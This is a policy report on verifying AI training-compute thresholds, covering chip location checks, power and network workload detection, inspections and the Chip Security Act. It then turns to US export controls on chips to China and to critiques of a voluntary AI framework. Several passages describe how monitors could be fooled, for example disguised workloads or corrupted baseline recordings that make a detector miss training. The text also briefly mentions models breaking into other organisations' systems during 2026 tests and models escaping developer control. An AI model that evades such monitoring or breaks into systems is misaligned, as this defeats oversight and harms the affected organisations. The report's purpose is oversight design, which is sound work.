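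They also give customer checks a medium rating. A check before a sale can expose a banned buyer behind a shell company, but it can't show what the buyer does afterwards. They give a lower rating to comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business.

Monitoring based on large clusters could be less effective if developers spread training over many sites. Cloud firms could respond by sharing each customer's running total of compute use with a regulator, which would then see that customer's use across all the firms. Koopmanschap and Barten favour tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility and then monitoring each chip individually. That approach doesn't depend on cluster size, but it costs more as the number of facilities grows.

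### Finding undeclared clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the third to fail first as violations require less compute.

Purchase records can show who owns most AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million went to unnamed owners in China, and the rest went to smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is, and Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

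Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s need, and missed every smaller one in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not involve owners who were trying to hide their data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

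Electricity records help narrow the search, but they also include other heavy users. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Smelters and paper mills also run around the clock.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. At the 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, 29 days to reach 10^25 and three days to reach the strictest proposed treaty cap. The gap is a serious problem for a treaty between rivals but a modest one for California or the EU, because a company that sells its models openly has little reason to hide a data centre.

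Whistleblowers could partly fill this gap. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protections for them. An employee might also reveal a false report about a known data centre, which no satellite could do. Small sites have fewer employees, so whistleblowing also becomes less reliable as facilities shrink.

### Inspections

Ansari agrees with Avellar and Grunewald that inspections are feasible now. Inspectors visit a data centre and compare chips' serial numbers with export or purchase records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but invasive, and too labour-intensive for routine use. The Commerce Department's export control bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. They propose using accredited private auditors, but no accreditation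 system exists yet.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they had shown inspectors dummy servers in place of equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm in advance whom they will meet, test that the machines run, and look for tampered labels. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which would be hard to do if the chips were gone.

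Such visits establish which chips are present. To check a FLOP total, a regulator would also need logs of what those chips did over several months.

### Checking what the chips compute

Software can often recognise AI training from a machine's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but only in settings where nobody tried to deceive them. Later tests included deception. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that two other 2026 studies reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy on ordinary workloads, but that detection fell sharply against some disguises the classifiers had not seen. In one of those studies, a second test restored detection to at least 98 per cent.

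Kimpson tested a different method that needs no examples of forbidden work. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model trained on permitted work flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These are strong results for a sensor that needs no help from the chip. But Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. At the same rate of false alarms, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it rests on one alarm, and a verifier could wait for simultaneous alarms from many chips, as would occur in a large run. The method also depends on permitted work being recorded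 honestly. An incomplete recording usually caused constant alarms, which a verifier would notice, but a corrupted one could make the monitor miss training without any sign of a fault. Verifiers would therefore need to control the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training.

Network sensors are another option for existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures the traffic into and out of a cluster in a way both the owner and the inspector can trust. The design is schematic, and the device would supply evidence for later checks but would not decide whether a workload was allowed.

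The most direct check would be a secure operation counter inside the chip. NVIDIA's H100 already has performance counters, but Ansari considers them weak evidence when the owner is dishonest, because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and four more years to deploy them widely. If work began now, secure counters would be in wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

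In another method, proof of training, the developer would save snapshots of the model during the run so that an inspector could repeat selected parts of the run and compare the results. This would test the reported figure directly, but researchers have not yet built a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites, because authorities can switch off a facility as a crude fallback if inspectors, cameras and sensors cannot resolve a doubt. That would work technically, but it would make every unresolved alarm extremely expensive, which is a good reason to develop better sensors first.

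### How chip location checks work

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested. The check also fails for chips that are in transit, in storage or deliberately offline.

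Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could support such a chip-location system for less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald think it could be running in about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. Both sources rate the system favourably, though *Mechanisms* warns that its precision is low. Low precision is enough to tell which country a chip is in, except near borders.

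### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), as published by Representative Huizenga's office, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. Huizenga (2026) proposed a milder version in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, under which the department would study the options, report to Congress within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year. Exporters might satisfy the rule with on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that keeps control of the chips, or timed signals. The department could also record each exported chip's location and user, and waive the requirements if they unduly harmed American competitiveness.

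By 9 December 2026 the House's final version of the annual defence policy bill included the act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

Even if Huizenga's bill passes, it will do little to verify training thresholds. It excludes chips inside the United States, where most AI compute is, and knowing a chip's location doesn't tell officials what it is being used to train. But the bill could give officials experience with the registries and audits that a broader scheme would need.

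### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have industry and NIST evaluate the technology before it mandated anything.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that prototypes already run on H100s and that NVIDIA has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also says the associations' demand is impossible to meet, because they want the technology proven at global scale before anyone has to deploy it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff privately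 told him location checks were feasible. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with Foster that much of the technology was already in NVIDIA's chips.

The industry's objection about feasibility is therefore weaker than its objection about testing. A prototype tested on a cooperative owner's chips does not show how the system would perform against smugglers. The June text partly addresses this by starting with a study and allowing audits instead of signals.

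A tracking mandate could also deter foreign buyers. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that it would create an impression of growing American government control over AI technology. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that six companies backing the bill instead expect verified chips to win faster export approvals and more sales. Neither side has offered sales evidence. Huizenga's amendment does not direct officials to require kill switches or new hardware, which should reassure some buyers, but it does not prohibit them either, and officials could require stronger mechanisms after a later review.

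### Privacy, secrets and security

Location checks reveal less than most other methods. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a chip could work out its own position and confirm only that it is in a permitted area. Workload monitoring is more intrusive because power and network traces may expose how a developer trains its models. Cloud records can reveal a customer's plans, and moving the records between countries may conflict with privacy law. Ansari warns that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a chip registry.

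Secure hardware has its own risks. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors, and the protections on current AI chips were not designed to withstand an owner with physical access. A flaw in a passive counter might produce false figures, but one in a remote off-switch could let an attacker shut down a data centre. Countries that import chips have another reason to resist off-switches, because Washington might control them. Tamper-evident hardware, which Ansari suggests, is a more realistic goal than an unbreakable chip. Like the seals nuclear inspectors use, it would show traces of cheating even if the cheating succeeded.

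### A convincing field trial

A trial of location checks would need thousands of chips in several countries, on ordinary commercial networks. An independent team would secretly move some of the chips and try to defeat the checks. The verifiers would record how many moves they caught, how quickly they caught them, and how often they wrongly accused owners of moving chips.

To check training totals, an auditor would estimate the compute used in real runs from cloud records, power data and inspections, without seeing the developer's figures. Some of these runs should be undeclared. The two sides would agree in advance how large an error to accept. Erben and colleagues found that two ways of estimating compute differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An error of that size would be acceptable for most models, but not for those close to a threshold.

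The number of planted violations also matters. If verifiers catch all of n independent violations, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. Catching 30 out of 30 would show only that the miss rate is below about 10 per cent, and showing that it is below 1 per cent would require catching about 300 out of 300. Kimpson's 188 episodes would imply a rate below 1.6 per cent if they were independent, but they all came from one chip on one day.

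The Commerce Department could run the location trial as part of the study in Huizenga's amendment. The trial of training totals would need a different sponsor, along with a developer and a cloud firm willing to open their records.

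## Do chip export controls make AI safer?

The Chip Security Act would help enforce the controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which are the main binding American rules on AI compute. These controls have deprived Chinese developers of a great deal of computing power. It is less clear whether they make AI safer, because they restrict who gets chips but mostly not what anyone trains with them.

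### The first controls and their revisions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its first broad restrictions on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. According to an overview on the legal site JD Supra, BIS presented them as a national security and foreign policy measure directed at technology that China used for advanced military purposes. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes a wider aim, to "choke off China’s access to the future of AI".

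CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes weaknesses in the first version of the controls. Regulators underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many slower chips. They also relied too much on interconnect speed (how fast chips exchange data), which manufacturers could easily adjust. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading foundry, although the controls were supposed to hold China at about 14 nanometres.

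BIS revised the rules in October 2023. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the revision, in effect from 17 November, kept the licence requirement for all of China and covered more chips and more countries. Hogan Lovells explains that exporters now also needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company whose head office or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese cloud firm could therefore no longer avoid the controls by putting its data centre in Malaysia.

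It could still rent chips there from someone else. The think tank CNAS (2023) listed cloud access among the issues the revision left unresolved. The gap came from an old legal interpretation. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

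BIS revised the controls again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). At the same time, the government added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that face special export restrictions.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last and most ambitious revision of the chip controls was the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries and companies. It also put export controls on the weights of some closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarise its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving large clusters to countries and companies that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". According to Hogan Lovells'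 *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, most of the rule would have applied from 15 May 2025, and approved data centres would have had to meet baseline security standards from January 2026.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and allied governments had objected to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But BIS left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which earlier requirements still applied. A separate rule issued the same week as the first, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), stayed in force. It requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise, for example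 by establishing that BIS has approved its designer.

### Sales to China resume

US policy on direct chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which NVIDIA had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Trump announced on 8 December that NVIDIA could sell China the more powerful H200, and AMD a comparable chip, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government.

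BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had presumed that they would refuse such licences, and now they would judge each application separately. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 that also stay under a limit on memory speed. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16).

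The rule published in the Federal Register attaches conditions to licences. The buyer must not use the chips for military purposes and must check its customers so that banned parties cannot gain remote access. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must list the remote users they expect in China, Russia and six other places. None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models that buyers train.

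The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the chip sales to China increase its ability to develop better frontier models. These sales have been small so far. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have legally entered mainland China under the new policy.

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on the headquarters test. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that the 2023 licence requirement was still fully in force and that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never affected it. Exporters therefore needed a licence to ship chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, as Crowell & Moring (2026) also advised clients. The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips instead of buying them.

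### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with renting chips. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

The first part applies to data centres abroad. Before sending advanced chips to one, an exporter has to find out whether the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies whose head office or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If the exporter knows that the data centre will do this, the exporter needs a licence, and officials decide case by case. The data centre also has to investigate its customers, including who owns them indirectly.

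"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is roughly 760 H100s. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, these chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^25. The rule therefore allows a Chinese company to rent enough computing power for ordinary business and much research, but not enough for a frontier training run. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several networked to work as one. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt because BIS considers them a smaller threat.

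If a data centre starts providing more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies after it has received its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day allowance covers some shipments that were already on their way.

The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these five because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Chips for companies with an American head office or ultimate parent are excluded if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exclusion covers only this second part, so an American company still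 needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers from abroad.

| Destination of the chips | Chinese companies' use | Licence needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|---|
| American company's data centre in Malaysia | None | No, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements |
| American company's data centre in Malaysia | Rent 2,000 H100s | Yes |
| Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia | None | Yes |
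| Japanese company's data centre in Japan | Rent 500 H100s | No |
| Japanese company's data centre in Japan | Rent 2,000 H100s | Yes |
| American company's data centre in Texas | Rent 2,000 H100s | No, since the chips stay in the United States |

The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from certain countries is not restricted. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

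Companies reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that NVIDIA told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused loans for related data centres. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. The rule may therefore reduce the supply of rented compute before officials decide any licence applications.

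### How much compute China has

China's own chips do not yet come close to replacing American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that it expects from NVIDIA. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the speed of an H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022. The main limit on production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028.

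The shortage is also visible in individual data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but too few good chips.

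Chinese developers do use Huawei's chips, however. According to DeepSeek, the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in December 2026 in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This shows that China can partly replace American chips for inference. It is much weaker evidence about frontier training, because serving a finished model is easier to spread over many weak chips than training a new one.

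Smuggling has made up for part of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had illegally reached China by the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute, and three-quarters of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Publicly alleged cases alone come to nearly 300,000, though courts have not ruled on most of them. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling the authorities and journalists have found, which Epoch AI assumed to be between 10 and 80 per cent.

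The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips with a total power capacity of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, and Nanos and colleagues repeated the figure in December. At about one kilowatt per chip, that is enough power for 1.5 million H100s, near the top of Epoch AI's range. The two estimates are hard to compare, because SemiAnalysis may count shipments from 2026 and newer chips do more computation per watt. Outsiders also cannot fully check the SemiAnalysis figure, because it comes from a supply chain model that the firm sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues support it with trade statistics, in which China records far more servers arriving from Taiwan than Taiwan records sending there, but those statistics also include ordinary servers without AI chips.

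Neither estimate covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If he is right, fully enforcing the new rule and the older ones could cut China's compute nearly in half, unless Chinese companies found other chips.

### Enforcement and diplomacy

The Megaspeed case suggests that full enforcement is unlikely. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented NVIDIA chips to Chinese firms, which was generally legal. American officials suspect that it also sent some chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. The investigation began in 2024, according to a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, NVIDIA stopped selling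 to Megaspeed, and officials visited the company.

In an audit late in 2025, NVIDIA could not find about 50,000 of the at least 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported, according to Grunewald. NVIDIA later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Two years into the investigation, officials and the manufacturer still had not publicly established whether tens of thousands of chips were missing. Location checks might have answered that question sooner.

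Diplomacy may have slowed enforcement further. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation.

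### A large gap in chips, a small gap in models

Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which trail the leading closed ones by only four to seven months on Epoch AI's indices. That lag is surprisingly short, given that Epoch AI's customs data suggest the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer with a seventh of the compute should need almost two years to match a rival's model.

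Several things could explain the difference. The customs data don't include chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Chinese developers can learn from published research and the outputs of American models. American companies divide their chips among many experiments and hundreds of millions of users, so the largest American training runs may not be seven times the size of the largest Chinese ones. The indices also compare only released models, and the leading companies may be further ahead with unreleased models.

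No one can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. The lag might have been shorter, or Chinese companies might have led. But the evidence suggests that the controls have reduced China's compute much more than the ability of its models. The lag could grow as training depends more on chips for reinforcement learning, and if the November rule ends large rentals.

### The case that controls buy time

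A lead helps safety if it gives a developer time to test a model or fix a problem before a rival overtakes it. If controls doubled the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated, American developers could pause for up to a year at the same risk. Controls also limit the number of companies near the frontier, so fewer would have to agree on a slowdown.

This benefit depends on someone choosing to slow down, and Trump dismissed the AI executives' call for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Three years earlier, CNAS had said the controls were meant to keep "as large a lead as possible over China". A government that wants the largest possible lead has little reason to give up any of it to be more careful, and no American rule requires developers to do so.

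BIS makes a different argument, which does not require anyone to slow down. In its November rule, it warns that a hostile government could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. Keeping chips from that government delays those uses. Even a few months can help against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the time to repair their software. The trusted-partner scheme in Order 14409 has the same purpose.

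Controls may also give the United States something to bargain with. China wants chips that only American companies and their suppliers can provide in large numbers, and the United States could in principle offer them in return for inspections or limits on dangerous training runs. Patel and colleagues add that renting out chips gives the United States more leverage than selling them, because it can cut off a data centre abroad almost immediately but cannot take back chips already in China.

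So far the United States has used this bargaining power for purposes other than AI safety. In September 2025 BIS extended some export restrictions to the affiliates of companies on its lists. On 9 October China restricted exports of rare earths, which many industries need. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* describes how the two governments then suspended both measures after talks between Trump and Xi. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the American suspension to 10 January 2027. The H200 decision brought in a fee. These deals show that chip controls are useful in negotiations, but neither included a commitment on AI safety.

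### The case that controls backfire

One objection is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that the United States would then lose both its lead in chips and its leverage. Patel and colleagues think access to rented NVIDIA chips makes China at least slightly less motivated to use its own. Huawei's production appears to be growing fast, from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to an estimated 1.5 million in 2026.

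The objection that controls push China to make its own chips is fairly weak for this decade, though stronger for the next, because China will probably need years to replace foreign technology however motivated it is. Much of Huawei's output has relied on foreign processors and memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and probably will not have its own until after 2030. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to trail NVIDIA by three to four years until at least 2030. China also restricted H20 imports after Washington had allowed them again, which suggests that it would pursue its own chips even without controls, although the earlier American controls may have contributed to that decision.

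A second objection, from Patel and colleagues, is that American officials can find out what Chinese developers are doing when they rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore, but not when they train models inside China. They prefer something closer to the Diffusion Rule, which would have managed access instead of ending it. SemiAnalysis earns money from the chip industry, and several of the benefits it lists are commercial, but the point about visibility holds. It is mostly about what officials could have seen, because until November 2026 BIS did not treat renting as an export, and American rules gave it no regular way to learn who large customers were. Case-by-case licences could now provide that information, if officials grant enough of them for Chinese companies to keep renting.

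Controls might also make an agreement harder to reach. A government that believes its rival is trying to hold it back will probably distrust that rival's proposals for limits, even well-meant ones. The rare-earth dispute shows how quickly one restriction can follow another, though the timing does not prove that China was retaliating. Controls could also harm safety work, because testing takes compute and a Chinese developer short of chips might cut its testing before its training. None of the evidence on Chinese compute shows whether this has happened.

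The most important objection for AI safety is that the controls do not apply to the developers with the most capable models. Those developers are American, as were the models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Requiring an export licence for a data centre in Thailand does not make such a model easier to control. The controls may even speed up frontier AI development if they leave more chips for American buyers, though the size of this effect is uncertain because other buyers compete for those chips.

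### Why chips abroad and not training at home

The legal reason is that Congress has given BIS broad power over exports but has given no agency comparable power over training. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can control exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries without consulting the public first. This power doesn't cover an American company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas, because no controlled item crosses a border or changes hands abroad. The Defense Production Act, the basis for the reporting rule proposed in 2024, lets the government ask companies for information but would be a doubtful basis for requiring licences.

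Export controls are also politically easier than a rule on domestic training. They have support in both parties as a measure against China, and foreign companies bear much of their cost. American chipmakers and server firms lose sales and have lobbied against some of the rules, but cloud companies headquartered in the United States keep their access to the five newly listed countries. A rule on domestic training would directly burden the companies that the administration wants to see succeed.

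The two policies are also consistent if the main danger is that the wrong government will have powerful AI. On that view, an American training run makes the country more secure and a Chinese one of the same size threatens it, so the developer's nationality matters more than the number of operations. The policies are much harder to reconcile if the danger comes from the model itself, because a model that escapes its developer's control, or helps anyone who asks for help making a biological weapon, is just as dangerous when its developer is American.

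The November rule also shows that the administration does not object to using compute as a measure. The rule requires a licence once Chinese companies use more than about 760 H100s in a foreign data centre. The 2024 proposal for domestic clusters would have required only reports, and only above about 100,000 H100s, roughly 130 times as many.

Nanos and colleagues point out that even Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such access, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, but the Senate has not yet done so. It would cover only remote access by foreigners, not training by American developers.

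## Is a voluntary framework without compute rules incomplete?

American compute rules now apply to a data centre in Thailand but not to a training run in Texas. Federal officials rely on the voluntary framework to learn about models trained in the United States. Few of the framework's many critics mention training runs. Most object that the administration has kept it secret, that companies can ignore it, or that it gives the president too much power. A compute threshold would not solve any of these problems.

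### What the critics object to

On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some details, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and procedures. They argued that sharing the text only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. They did not ask for compute rules, but publication would show whether the framework contains any.

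In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner objects to the president's power over model releases and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". He first cites the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models on 12 June. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner fears that a president could use this power to favour a company he had invested in, or to give his own party early access to a model before an election.

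OpenAI complied with a request, but nobody knows what officials would have done if it had refused. Conner mentions Biden's requirements for AI and cloud companies only to call them small compared with Trump's programme. He wants Congress to limit and supervise the government's power to restrict models, but does not ask it to collect data on training.

Mingyan Liu makes a nearly opposite complaint in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). She calls the order "soft law", meaning rules that ask companies to behave well without legally requiring it. Soft law is quick to write and easy to change, and companies that help draft it have less reason to fight it. But she warns that treating it as permanent could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Liu and Conner can both be right, because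 the order has no penalties of its own but the government can threaten companies with other laws.

ARI (2026) and its allies sent a second letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, which focuses more on catastrophe. They cite the summer's incidents and ask for binding safety standards set by the government, independent audits, and closer examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Their list of minimum safeguards does not include reporting of training runs.

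Some earlier American proposals included compute. Microsoft's 2023 policy blueprint called for advance notice of large training runs and licences for the data centres that carry them out, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing for developers whose systems crossed a compute threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The bill as introduced in the Senate also asks for proposals on continuous monitoring of AI hardware. A bill in the previous Congress would have created a safety review office and provided for oversight of frontier models, chips and cloud services together. All these proposals came before Order 14409, so they are alternatives to its approach rather than criticisms of it.

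### What compute reporting would add

The framework has four possible gaps that matter for safety. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal is a useful benchmark for judging whether compute reporting would close them. It called for quarterly notices of current and planned training runs, with follow-up questions from the department.

Under the framework, officials learn only about models that developers bring to them. A compute reporting rule would close most of this gap because it would apply even to companies that hadn't joined the framework or didn't think their models were dangerous. It would also cover open-weight models, which the framework reportedly leaves out. The gap is probably narrow for now, because OpenAI and xAI trained the three models publicly known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and both are cooperating with the White House through the Joint Commitment. It would widen if a major developer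 withdrew or a new one reached the frontier, and it is already much wider in India and Australia, which depend on foreign developers. Neither the framework nor compute reporting would reliably find a dangerous model trained with far less compute.

The framework's review also comes shortly before release, when training is over. Compute reporting would partly fix this by telling officials months earlier that a large model was coming. They could then prepare tests, find staff to run them, and ask how the developer planned to protect the model's weights. Without this preparation, an agency might not finish testing before a deadline. OpenAI has proposed compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but would let a developer release its model if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier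 AI*, points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

Notifying officials of a run would not give them the power to stop it or attach conditions to it. Officials might also learn of some runs only after those runs had ended, because a company with as many chips as OpenAI could plan, start and finish a run between two quarterly reports.

According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects reviews before release but proposes that companies give the government partly trained models, and staff to help with them. Officials could then test for dangerous abilities as they emerged during training. If the arrangement stayed voluntary, a company could still withhold a model, but compute reporting would help officials notice that it was missing.

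A third gap is models that companies use internally for months before release, or never release. Compute reporting would again close part of this gap, because the duty to report would begin with training, whether or not the company planned to sell the model. Officials would know that the model existed, but not whether the developer's staff were using it to write code or whether it was running experiments with little supervision. To learn that, they would need reports on internal use, like the summaries of risk assessments that California already requires from large developers.

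Compute reporting would do little about the fourth gap, that the order's test covers only cyberattacks. A FLOP total does not show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Officials would need more tests, some of which do not exist. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. She finds no agreed evaluation methods even for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

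This shortage of tests is also the best argument for keeping compute as a backup. If nobody can measure a dangerous ability, an unusually large training run is one of the few early signs that a model might have it. The sign is weak, but it may justify a closer look at the developer's precautions.

### The incidents of 2026 as a test

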